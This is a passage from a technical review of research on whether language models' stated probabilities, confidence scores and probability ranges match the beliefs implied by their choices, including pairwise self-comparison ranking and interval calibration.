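| Qwen 3.6 35B, none | 71.4% | 58.8% | 45.3% | 44.5% |

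A model can fail this test and still have a stable belief. The noisy agent from the earlier example has one, and its choices follow a logit curve with a sharpness of 20. If it gave the event a probability near 50% and met each threshold once, it would show a single switch point only about 85% of the time. GPT-5.5 without reasoning came close to that figure. Qwen 3.6 fell far below it, so its choices either were much noisier than the agent's or did not follow one belief.

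Where there was a single switch point, Sun and colleagues compared it with the stated probability. The two agreed well for the first three settings in the table and less well for Llama 4 Scout and Qwen 3.6. The thresholds were ten points apart, so a switch point locates a belief only to within that range, and smaller differences would not show up. The comparison also leaves out more than half of Qwen's answers to the harder questions, which probably makes the model look more consistent than it was.

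Some errors arise after a model has formed its belief. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the probability of an event and asked it only to choose an action. With medium reasoning it reliably chose the better action, but without reasoning it did so only 87% to 90% of the time. An observer who inferred beliefs from the choices made without reasoning would have mistaken errors in weighing the consequences for uncertainty about the event.

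### What stated probabilities leave out

If a stated probability contains everything a model uses to make a decision, the decision shouldn't add information about the true outcome beyond that probability. Yamin and colleagues tested this on 200 cases in each of four medical tasks, with GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The model stated a probability in one conversation, and in another it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred. The decision added information in all 16 combinations of model and task.

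Yamin and colleagues measured how much this mattered by predicting the diagnosis from the stated probability, with and without the action. Adding the action reduced the squared error by 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout and by 5% to 6% for the other models. The improvement was clearly above zero in only half of the 16 combinations.

This result can occur even when a single degree of belief underlies both what a model states and what it does. Suppose a model believes the probability is 20% for one group of patients and 40% for another, and is right about both, but writes "30%" every time. If it defers only for the second group, its action shows which group a patient belongs to, so taking the action into account improves the prediction. The model's belief contained this information, which was lost when it wrote the number. Smolin and Wilder ran a similar test using z, inferred from all 16 answers,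 in place of one stated probability. For highly capable models, the actions then added little information about the outcome. This fits the explanation, although the two studies used different models and measured the remaining information differently.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, present stronger evidence that a single number is not enough to describe a model's confidence. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers. They measured confidence from token probabilities and, in a separate prompt, had the model rate its confidence in its answer on a ten-step scale. Then they repeated the questions with an option to abstain. In all four models, each measure helped predict when the model would abstain, even after controlling for the other. The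 two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models have a confidence signal with more than one dimension. But two imprecise readings of the same number would also each improve the prediction, just as two imprecise thermometers give a better estimate than one. They also found that a model's internal activity predicted each measure better than the other measure did, which either explanation would account for. Comparing models with one and two hidden numbers, as Smolin and Wilder did, would be a more direct test. Kumaran and colleagues also studied a different question, confidence in a model's own answer, which could involve a separate check of that answer.

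They also changed confidence directly. They found a pattern in the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B that distinguished high-confidence from low-confidence questions, and added or subtracted it while the model answered. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they pushed confidence down as far as they could, and on 7.0% when they pushed it up. The correlations in the other studies can't show that confidence causes a choice. This experiment comes closer, but they defined high confidence by how strongly the model favoured its best answer over abstaining, so the pattern may have pushed the model towards answering as well as making it more confident.

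In another part of the study, the models were told to abstain unless their confidence exceeded a given percentage. GPT-4o was far more cautious than instructed. When its confidence was 80%, after rescaling to match its accuracy, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. An observer who treated that threshold as the model's confidence would have underestimated it by about 34 percentage points. Other models can be too willing to answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models stated useful confidence levels but kept answering when wrong answers carried heavy penalties. A simple rule applied to their stated confidence would have lost much less. In both cases the model had usable confidence, but its decision rule would have misled anyone inferring that confidence from its choices.

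In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four non-reasoning models answer a question and report their confidence, then decide whether to give the answer to a user. Reported confidence was more closely related to that decision than to whether the answer was right. So when a stated probability predicts a model's choices well, the two may share the same errors.

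### Choices without accurate reasons

Models are worse at reporting why they chose something. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without reasoning. The models chose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety. They also named the attribute that mattered most.

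Freedman and Toni used each model's choices in 400 problems to estimate how much weight it gave to each attribute. These weights correctly predicted 80.4% of its choices in 100 new problems. But the model named the attribute with the most influence, according to these weights, only 61.0% of the time. Some of the mismatches occurred because the top two attributes had similar influence. The named and inferred attributes disagreed in 42% of cases where the top two were closest in influence, and in 11% of cases where they were furthest apart.

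When the attribute inferred from a model's choices differed from the one the model named, the inferred attribute was usually the better guide to what drove the choice. In 314 such cases, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute from the prompt. The choice changed 59% of the time when they removed the inferred attribute and 36% of the time when they removed the named one. This is a good argument for using choices to infer a model's reasons and priorities, but a model could misreport what drove its decision and still state an accurate probability.

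Training can also improve a model's stated beliefs much more than its decisions, or the reverse. Sun and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-8B to forecast hail in an artificial weather task, and measured losses on a scale where 100 points is the largest possible loss. When they rewarded only accurate probabilities, the loss due to wrong stated beliefs fell by 12.5 points, but the total loss from the model's decisions fell by only 2.4. When they rewarded only good decisions, the total loss fell by 18.4 points and the loss due to wrong stated beliefs fell by 2.0. If the model had used a single degree of belief for both, improving one should have improved the other. This is some of the clearest evidence against a shared belief, but it comes from a small model, and the weather task was an extreme case. On the task with tables of observations, rewarding accurate probabilities improved decisions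 by nearly as much as rewarding both.

### Beliefs that change between conversations

A model that reasons before answering may reach a different view each time. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason through 30 cases in each domain without giving a probability. They sampled five pieces of reasoning per case, then continued each one five times, getting a probability each time. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, and the rest came from differences between answers that followed the same reasoning.

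They also continued each piece of reasoning with all 16 prompts. One answer generally predicted another better, sometimes much better, when both followed the same reasoning, but predictions still beat chance when the reasoning differed. The two models therefore had a rough belief about each case, which varied somewhat between conversations.

The urn method starts a new conversation for every choice, so it would combine choices based on different beliefs. An experimenter could copy Smolin and Wilder's design by having the model reason about the flood once and then offering each bet as a separate continuation of that reasoning. Repeating the search with new reasoning would show how much the range depends on the reasoning. The initial reasoning must not include a final probability, or the model could apply that number to every bet.

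The contradictory forecasts in *From Prompts to Posteriors* came from separate conversations, while stronger models were mostly coherent within one dialogue. A model that can see its earlier answers may adjust later ones to fit, so coherence within a dialogue is weaker evidence of a stable belief than coherence across conversations. Sun and colleagues saw the same effect with decisions. Qwen3-8B lost less when it decided right after stating a probability than when it decided in a new conversation, although the probability was no more accurate.

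### Inconsistencies that an opponent could exploit

Other researchers emphasise how often models contradict themselves. In the study where models of the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 generation often bet against their own probabilities, good calibration did not guarantee consistent behaviour. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025), another version of that paper, also found that a model's task performance poorly predicted the size of the gap between its confidence and its actions. Smolin and Wilder cite *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) among the evidence that models' stated probabilities violate the axioms of probability.

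Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, explains how to measure incoherence without knowing the right answers. The paper reviews work by others who built Dutch books against models' probabilities and money pumps against their preferences, but it tests no models itself. A money pump is a series of trades that leaves the model with less than it started with, even though it accepts each one. Andrews proposes scoring a set of probabilities by the largest profit per dollar staked that an opponent could guarantee by betting against them. The score is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

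This score could penalise caution when applied to choices. The switch points in the flood example imply prices of 0.45 for a bet on the flood and 0.35 for a bet against it. If the model would sell at those prices, an opponent could buy both bets for 0.80 and collect 1 whatever happened. The guaranteed profit would be 10 cents if the total stake were limited to one dollar. But a cautious model would only buy at those prices, so nobody could exploit it this way.

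Andrews notes that ambiguity-averse agents, which prefer known odds to unknown ones, fail the standard test of whether choices fit one set of probabilities and one set of values. Yet some people might want an AI system to be ambiguity-averse. Economists have developed tests that allow for ambiguity aversion and applied them to people's portfolio choices. According to Andrews, no one appears to have run even the standard test on language models' choices. Running both kinds of test would show whether a model that fails the standard one is incoherent or just ambiguity-averse.

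### Capability, task or measure?

More capable models are usually more consistent. Smolin and Wilder found this across nine models, and earlier studies reviewed in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models break logical and probabilistic rules less often. Differences between models could have many causes, so Sun and colleagues' comparison of GPT-5.5 with and without reasoning is more informative. On the hardest questions, the model had a single switch point in 84% of cases without reasoning and 100% with it. Much of the older evidence of inconsistency comes from models that answered immediately or are now several generations old.

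However, capability doesn't explain everything, and Pal and colleagues' finding about task performance counts against it as an explanation. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether a model's probability for a disease equalled the weighted average of the probabilities it gave after learning one more fact about the patient. Most models did badly, none was consistently best, and models whose decisions matched their stated probabilities did not necessarily do well.

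The task matters too. With the same four models, Yamin and colleagues found that adding the action reduced prediction error by an average of 16% for heart disease and 2% for childhood fever. Smolin and Wilder's prompts contained most of the evidence the model needed for its judgement, whereas forecasts about world events depend more on what a model recalls, which may vary more between conversations. Nobody appears to have run the same tests on the same current models for both kinds of task, so it is hard to separate the effect of the task from that of the model.

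Much of the disagreement probably arises because studies measure coherence differently. Suppose a model has a stable belief about each event, but its stated probabilities vary around that belief with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If its beliefs about two events are 20 points apart, it will rank them correctly more than 99% of the time and score very well on concordance. But if it states probabilities for an event and its opposite in separate conversations, their sum will typically miss 100% by several points, and an opponent could exploit almost every pair. Researchers could therefore judge the same model highly coherent or incoherent, depending on which measure they use.

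A probability range needs the stricter kind of consistency, because its width comes from how far two matching probabilities together fall short of 100%. Averaging over many replies removes this kind of random variation, but not an effect of wording that shifts every reply in the same direction. In the earlier bag-of-chips example, the shortfall was 8 points. If the wording of the bets lowered each matching probability by 4 points, a model with an exact probability would produce the same shortfall. Concordance could still be high, because shifting every case by the same amount doesn't change their order.

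## Does asking which answer a model trusts more give better confidence scores?

Someone deciding which of a model's answers to check first needs only a ranking by reliability, not probabilities. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, obtained such a ranking by having models compare their own answers. Each model first answered a set of questions. The researchers then showed it two of the questions at a time, along with its answers, and asked, "Which question are you more confident in answering correctly?" An algorithm turned the model's picks into a score for each answer.

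The model is forced to choose, but it only reports a comparison and has no prize to win, so the method falls between stated confidence and the choice-based measures. Its main attraction is that it avoids coarse numbers. In earlier work that Shrivastava and colleagues cite, GPT-4 gave a confidence of exactly 0.9 to half of the questions from 12 datasets. Comparisons could help if the model can tell which of two answers is less reliable even when it would give both 0.9.

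### From picks to scores

For each question, Shrivastava and colleagues chose up to 15 others at random and had the model compare it with each one. Questions were also chosen as partners for others, so with 15 partners each, a question took part in about 30 comparisons. They treated the questions as players in a tournament and rated them with three established methods.

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a positive score s. The chance that the language model picks answer i over answer j is

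s_i / (s_i + s_j)

This is the earlier formula for choice noise, with the logarithms of the scores in place of probabilities. The log-likelihood of all the picks is

Σ log [s_w / (s_w + s_l)]

where the sum runs over the comparisons, w is the answer picked and l is the other one. A computer searches for the scores that make this sum as large as possible, minus a small penalty for extreme scores. Without the penalty, an answer that won every comparison would get an infinite score.

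Suppose a model picks its chemistry answer over its law answer, law over algebra, and algebra over chemistry. These picks form a circle, so the scores that fit them best are all equal. Equal scores give the three picks a likelihood of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 0.125, while scores of 2 for chemistry, 1 for law and 1/2 for algebra give 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5, or about 0.09.

Suppose the model compares each pair again and makes the same picks, except that it now prefers chemistry to algebra. Chemistry has won three of its four comparisons, law two and algebra one. Without the penalty, the best-fitting scores are about 2.13 for chemistry, 1 for law and 0.47 for algebra.

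| Pair | Picks for the first answer | Chance according to the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry or law | 2 of 2 | 68% |
| Law or algebra | 2 of 2 | 68% |
| Chemistry or algebra | 1 of 2 | 82% |

The fit treats the choice that made the preferences circular as noise. Shrivastava and colleagues then rescale the scores so that the lowest in the pool is 0 and the highest is 1, which gives law a score of 0.32.

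Elo ratings, which come from chess, change after every comparison. Each answer starts at 1,000 points. The expected chance that the eventual winner wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((loser's rating − winner's rating)/K))

The winner gains K × (1 − this chance) and the loser loses the same amount, so a surprising result moves the ratings more. With K at 400, the first pick in the circle moves chemistry to 1,200 and law to 800. After all three picks, law has 1,104 points, algebra 1,075 and chemistry 821. The picks favour none of the three answers, so these differences come only from the order in which the algorithm processed the picks.

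*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Elo as taking noisy steps towards the Bradley-Terry fit, and recommends Bradley-Terry when all comparisons are available at once. Smaller steps normally make Elo ratings more stable. In Shrivastava and colleagues' version, however, K sets both the step size and the rating scale, so changing K only stretches or shrinks the ratings.

The third method, TrueSkill, gives each answer a mean and a standard deviation, and the standard deviation shrinks as comparisons accumulate. The choice of algorithm mattered little. For each language model, the three algorithms' average results were within one percentage point of each other.

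### Results on models from 2023 and 2024

Shrivastava and colleagues tested five models on 250 questions from each of 14 multiple-choice question sets, covering subjects such as medicine, law, chemistry and common sense. They compared the method with stated confidence and with a form of self-consistency. In this form, the model answers each question 15 times and states its confidence each time, and a formula combines the results into one answer and one score.

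Their main measure averages selective accuracy over every possible cut-off. They rank the answers from highest to lowest score, find the accuracy of the top answer, the top two, the top three and so on, and average these accuracies. If a model gets three of four answers right and the wrong one ranks last, the average is 94%. If the wrong one ranks first, it is 48%. The table shows this measure and the AUROC, with TrueSkill as the algorithm for comparisons.

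| Model | Selective accuracy: stated | Self-consistency | Comparisons | AUROC: stated | Self-consistency | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.3% | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 81.3% | 82.3% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.7% | 81.1% | 81.8% | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 85.4% | 87.1% | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 86.5% | 86.4% | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

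With the best algorithm for each model, comparisons raised selective accuracy by an average of 3.5 percentage points over stated confidence and 1.7 points over self-consistency. Llama accounts for more than half of the gain over self-consistency, which averages only 0.9 points across the other four models. Llama's stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so it had the most to gain. With comparisons, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did 1.1 points better than with stated confidence but slightly worse than with self-consistency.

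Comparisons do less well on AUROC. They clearly beat stated confidence for every model, but they beat self-consistency only for Llama and, by a small margin, Gemini. AUROC and selective accuracy may disagree because self-consistency can change the answer itself. Selective accuracy rises when more answers are right, even if the scores are no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude, the evidence doesn't show that comparisons separate them better than repeated sampling with the same amount of compute.

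The advantage also depended on the subject. For Llama, comparisons gave the best results on all the science and mathematics sets. In college chemistry, selective accuracy was 75% with comparisons and 59% with stated confidence. Self-consistency did better than comparisons on all three commonsense sets.

Adding comparisons helped Llama more than GPT-4o. Llama's gain over self-consistency with the same number of calls rose from 2.2 points at 5 calls per question to 4.9 at 15. GPT-4o's gain rose from 0.9 points at 5 calls to 1.8 at 10, then stopped growing. Even 5 calls use more compute than stated confidence, which comes with the answer in a single call.

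When Shrivastava and colleagues hid GPT-4o's answers and asked it which question was harder, selective accuracy fell from 87.2% to 81.9%. That is only about two points below the accuracy achieved using stated confidence, so much of the signal comes from how hard a question looks, and seeing the answer adds to it. Asking GPT-4o to explain each comparison lowered selective accuracy slightly, from 87.2% to 86.8%, and the model sometimes invented evidence that made it confident in both answers.

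### Do newer models still need comparisons?

No published study appears to have repeated the full experiment on the leading models of 2026. Smaller tests on more recent models have given mixed results. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, had GPT-4.1-mini say which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. For pairs where it got one right and the other wrong, they measured how often it had picked the question it answered correctly. This share can be compared directly with the AUROC of its stated confidence.

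| Questions | Stated confidence | Single comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Comparisons did better on four of the six sets, but did worse than chance on questions about common misconceptions. Familiar myths may make these questions look easy, which would mislead a model that judges difficulty by appearance. The model chose between questions before answering either one, which probably put comparisons at a disadvantage, given what happened when Shrivastava and colleagues hid the answers. The scores also come from single comparisons, and combining many would reduce the noise. The order of the questions had little effect, since the model picked the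 first one 55% of the time.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports that the method failed on a different task, matching anonymous online profiles. GPT-5.2 proposed matches and stated its confidence in each, and GPT-5-mini then compared the matches in 15 rounds. When the researchers set the cutoff so that 90% of the matches they kept were correct, ranking by the comparisons found 3.6% of all true matches and ranking by stated confidence found 8.7%. However, the paper notes that GPT-5.2 is much stronger than GPT-5-mini, so the result can't show which method is better for a single model.

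Some newer models use the scale for stated confidence more fully. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *ConfidenceBench* that Claude Opus 4.6 spread its scores over the whole range and was more accurate when its scores were higher. Nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's scores were either close to 25% or above 80%. The benchmark's questions encourage a wide spread, because a quarter of them are about facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

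The same difference appears in ordinary work. In *EarthRecord* (2026), models answered questions about satellite images of land. Gemini 3 Flash stated a confidence of at least 0.9 in 89% of its runs, compared with 37% for GPT-6.1 Terra, 5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 2% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers between 90 and 100 on a 100-point scale, while Claude Fable 5 spread its answers out more.

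Clustering is less harmful when the few values a model uses still separate right answers from wrong ones. In Dai and Wang's study, GPT-5.2 wrote "95" for 42% of its answers, yet its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.88. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote "100" for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those were right, and its AUROC was 0.79. Changing the scale to 0–20 made every model's confidence reflect its accuracy slightly better. This change requires no extra queries, so it makes sense to try it before running 15 comparisons per question.

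On easy questions, stated confidence may leave little room for improvement. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that on 99 trivia questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.96 for a DeepSeek model and 0.94 for a Claude Sonnet model. The DeepSeek model got only about nine questions wrong, so its AUROC is imprecise. In *EarthRecord*, stated confidence had AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.85 for the two Claude models and GPT-6.1 Terra, which leaves more room for comparisons to help.

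Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, also trained models on about 70,000 comparisons between two attempts at the same mathematics problem, with a larger model labelling which attempt was more trustworthy. After further training on mathematics, a model with 14 billion parameters was better at solving problems and declining questions it couldn't answer than one that hadn't been trained on the comparisons. But the larger model saw the correct answer when it labelled the attempts, so the trained model learned to judge reasoning rather than report its own confidence. Steyvers and colleagues trained models to compare their own confidence, but this did not reliably improve the models' stated confidence.

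### Scores that depend on the pool

Even a perfect ranking doesn't show how likely any answer is to be right. Suppose a model's confidence in three answers is 95%, 90% and 85%, and its confidence in three others is 45%, 40% and 35%. If it compares answers only within each group, it could make the same picks in both. After rescaling, the answer at 85% gets a score of 0 and the one at 45% a score of 1.

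In the Bradley-Terry formula, doubling every score leaves every chance of winning unchanged, so the picks determine only the ratios between scores. For the same reason, *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) notes that only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful. If the model never compares one group of answers in a pool with another, even indirectly, the picks can't determine the ratios between the two groups' scores.

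*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) shows the danger of treating these scores as probabilities. The researchers looked for the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of less competent people to overestimate themselves, in models answering programming questions. They rescaled Elo and TrueSkill scores to between 0 and 1, averaged them, subtracted the model's accuracy and interpreted the difference as overconfidence.

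But the rescaled scores of a whole pool can average about 0.5 whether the model is strong or weak. A model that is right 90% of the time would then look underconfident by 40 percentage points, and one that is right 30% of the time would look overconfident by 20. The calculation could therefore produce a Dunning-Kruger effect even if both models had perfectly accurate confidence. This objection doesn't apply to the paper's other result, which reports the effect with stated confidence.

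The chance that an answer wins a comparison also differs from the chance that it is right. If a model is 90% sure of one answer and 80% sure of another, and compares them without error, it picks the first every time. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, show how much this difference can matter. They started with a small model that accurately predicted the outcomes of a simulated robot pushing a cube. They then trained its probabilities to fit truthful comparisons, where the winner was the outcome closer to what had happened.

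An outcome that never occurs can win such a comparison by resembling one that does. Training moved between 33 and 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that never occurred in any of the simulated cases for that situation. Training with a formula that took the judge's rule into account avoided this error on the same comparisons. The comparisons were about closeness, not confidence, so the size of the error doesn't carry over to confidence comparisons. But more comparisons would not have corrected the error, because the original formula was fitting the wrong quantity.

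### What the standard errors measure

Bradley-Terry scores come with standard errors, and it is tempting to read these as the model's uncertainty about its answer. They measure something else. For an answer that wins about half of its 30 comparisons, the standard error of log s is roughly

1/√(30 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.37

if the other scores are known. With 120 comparisons it falls to about 0.18, although the model knows no more about the question than before. The same is true of the standard deviations in TrueSkill and of intervals that researchers get by resampling the comparisons and refitting the scores.

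An answer with an exact probability of 60% and one with a probability range of 40% to 80% could therefore have equally small standard errors. Mixed picks can't identify the second answer, because choice noise can produce them too. Some versions of Bradley-Terry allow ties, such as the one *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) uses to rank texts by how certain they sound. Letting a model call ties between its own answers would help only partly, because a tie could mean that both are equally likely to be right or that the model can't rank them.

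### Anchoring the scores

One way to turn scores into probabilities is to add questions with known answers, or anchors, to the pool. Suppose there are 500 anchors, and the model correctly answered 41 of the 50 whose scores are closest to a new answer's score. The new answer then has an estimated 82% chance of being right, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 points either way. Steyvers and colleagues use a similar accuracy curve to convert the consistency of repeated answers into probabilities. Using the same anchors in every pool would also make scores from different pools comparable, and a user with only one new question could compare it with the anchors. The estimate assumes that the new question resembles the anchors, so that answers with the same score are equally likely to be right.

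Reference lotteries could anchor the scores without questions whose answers are known. The experimenter would rewrite each answer as a bet that pays $100 if the answer is right, and add lotteries that pay $100 with a stated probability. Suppose the fitted values of log s are 0.2 for a 60% lottery, 0.9 for a 70% lottery and 0.55 for the bet on an answer. The bet is halfway between the two lotteries, so its matching probability is about 65%. The experimenter should check that the scores also predict direct choices between bets and lotteries, since a general tendency to choose options with stated odds would lower the matching probability of every answer.

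Lottery anchors measure the confidence implied by the model's choices, while known questions measure how often the model is right. If the lotteries put an answer at 90%, but the model is right on only 70% of known questions with similar scores, its choices are overconfident by about 20 points. Known questions can correct this error, which remains in a score based on lotteries alone. Someone deciding whether to rely on the answer needs the 70% figure, and someone predicting the model's bets needs the 90% figure.

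If the pool also contained bets *against* each answer, the scores could reveal probability ranges too, because a cautious model's matching probabilities for the bets on and against an answer add up to less than 100%, and the shortfall grows as its range widens. None of these studies included bets against an answer or lotteries in the pool, so their scores can't distinguish a model that is unsure how likely an answer is to be right from one that is confident the chance is middling.

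## How do stated ranges, sampling spread and token probabilities differ from ranges inferred from choices?

Inferring one range from a model's choices can take nearly a thousand calls, but the model can state a range in a single reply. Sampling an answer several times or reading its token probabilities also takes far fewer calls. However, the results of these quicker methods can differ from a range inferred from choices even when every measurement is sound, because the methods don't all measure uncertainty about the same thing.

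### Prices and ranges that a model writes

Yang and colleagues asked models for both betting prices and probability ranges. To get prices, they showed the model a question with a list of possible answers and asked, for each answer, the most it would pay for a bet that pays $1 if that answer is right. They told the model to consider different ways of reading the question and to make the prices add up to exactly $1, and a program repeated the request until they did and none was negative. The uncertainty score is the entropy of the prices, which is zero if one bet costs the whole dollar and highest if all the bets cost the same.

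The idea comes from de Finetti, but the model places no bets, so its prices are a form of stated confidence. Requiring the prices to add up to $1 also hides any range in the model's probabilities. A cautious agent that gives each of two answers a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 would pay at most $0.30 for a bet on either one, so its two prices would add up to at most $0.60. The remaining $0.40 is the width of its range, but the prompt requires the model to allocate it anyway. The entropy can therefore show how evenly a model divides its probability between answers, but not how unsure it is about that division.

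To get ranges, Yang and colleagues ask for the lowest plausible and highest defensible probability of each answer. The lower probabilities must not add up to more than 1, and a program again repeats the request until they pass. The upper probabilities should add up to at least 1, but the program doesn't check this because the score for a list of answers ignores them. That score is

1 − Σ lower probabilities

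If the lower probabilities of three answers are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, they sum to 0.8 and the score is 0.2, the share of the probability that the model has not assigned to any answer. With two answers, the same calculation gave the width of the cautious model's range in the flood example.

With three or more answers, the score is only an upper limit on the imprecision. The exact measure is the widest range for any answer or group of answers, such as "the first or the second". If three answers have ranges of 0.5 to 0.6, 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.2, the range for each answer and each pair is 0.1 wide. The exact imprecision is therefore 0.1, half the score of 0.2. Yang and colleagues use the upper limit because the number of groups to check doubles with each additional answer.

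Judging whether a particular answer is right by the width of its probability range treats a range of 0.45 to 0.50 as more certain than one of 0.80 to 0.95, although the second answer is much more likely to be right. A user deciding which answers to trust would also need to look at how high the range is.

### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

Yang and colleagues tested whether the two scores measure different things by giving GPT-5-mini an artificial puzzle. The model saw examples of words before and after a hidden transformation, and had to transform a new word the same way. The rule replaced each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, then moved the last letter to the front, so APPLE became RNCCY. Each letter of the result also had a fixed chance of appearing in lower case, so RnCCy was possible.

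More examples can reduce the model's ignorance of the rule, but not the ambiguity created by the random lower case, because the model can't learn from them which letters it will affect.

Yang and colleagues put 80 examples in the prompt and raised the chance of lower case from 0% to 50%. The entropy of the prices and the uncertainty implied by ordinary stated confidence both rose roughly in proportion, but the imprecision of the stated ranges barely changed. They then fixed the chance at 25% and varied the number of examples. With more examples, the model made fewer errors and its ranges narrowed to match, but its ordinary stated confidence did not reflect the improvement.

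This resembles the experiment with bags of chips, in which students' ranges narrowed as they saw more draws. But the model's range might narrow in response to the number of examples alone. A prompt with 80 copies of the same example would help rule this out, because the copies would make the prompt longer but add little information about the rule.

### Do stated ranges predict errors better?

The advantage was smaller on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of three sets and measured how well several scores separated right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the AUROC on questions with only one right answer.

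| Measure | GPT-5: MMLU-Pro | GPT-5: MAQA | GPT-5: AmbigQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro: MMLU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro: MAQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro: AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Stated confidence, after listing four answers | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Width of stated range | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Spread of stated probabilities over five runs | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
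| Agreement between five answers | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Sampled judgement that the answer is true | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

For GPT-5, asking for a range worked about as well as asking for one number. For Gemini, asking for a range raised the AUROC by about 0.05 on average compared with asking for one number, and by 0.03 compared with asking for confidence after listing four answers. The measures based on sampling did much worse, but they used only five samples, which allow few possible scores, so many answers got the same score. More samples might have narrowed the gap.

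The entropy of the betting prices identified questions with several right answers better than semantic entropy, a measure of sampling spread, and better than asking the model directly whether the question was ambiguous. Yang and colleagues also compared the price entropy with an estimate of each question's true ambiguity, calculated from how often the question and each answer occur together in a large body of text. The price entropy ranked pairs of questions in the same order as this estimate 73% of the time, compared with 66% for a standard entropy score.

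The study did not include bets between an event and a lottery. Its closest test compared rules for predicting the model's own choice of answer. The best rule was to pick the answer with the highest lower probability, as a cautious agent would. This is weak evidence that the stated ranges guide decisions, because that answer will often have the highest upper probability too.

### Intervals for quantities are often too narrow

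Most other studies of stated ranges collect intervals meant to contain some quantity, such as next year's silver deficit, with a given probability. Such an interval differs from a range for a probability because it may need to be wide even when a model has every probability exactly right. For example, the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin will be between 42 and 58 about 90% of the time. Researchers can also check intervals by counting how many contain the true value. They can't check a probability range for a single flood that way, because they observe only whether the river floods, not how probable the flood was.

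*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions drawn from news articles, and let them search older articles first. The share of intervals containing the true value ranged from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models gave wider intervals when their estimates were less accurate, but the intervals were still too narrow. Most models' intervals contained the true value more than 80% of the time for quantities between 1 and 10, but less than 65% for quantities above 100,000.

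*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results. Eleven models estimated 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs without searching, and their 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, which was tested in both studies, the figure was about 43%. When Qin and Andriushchenko gave it background information, its 90% intervals contained the true value 65% to 73% of the time.

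The share of intervals that contain the truth depends heavily on the questions and the prompt. Some of Hobor and colleagues' questions asked for a "95% confidence interval" for a survey statistic. Statisticians also use that term for a range that describes the survey's sampling error, and some models may have tried to give that much narrower range instead of expressing their own uncertainty. More reasoning did not consistently help in this study, though it helped Claude Opus 4.5 in the other one.

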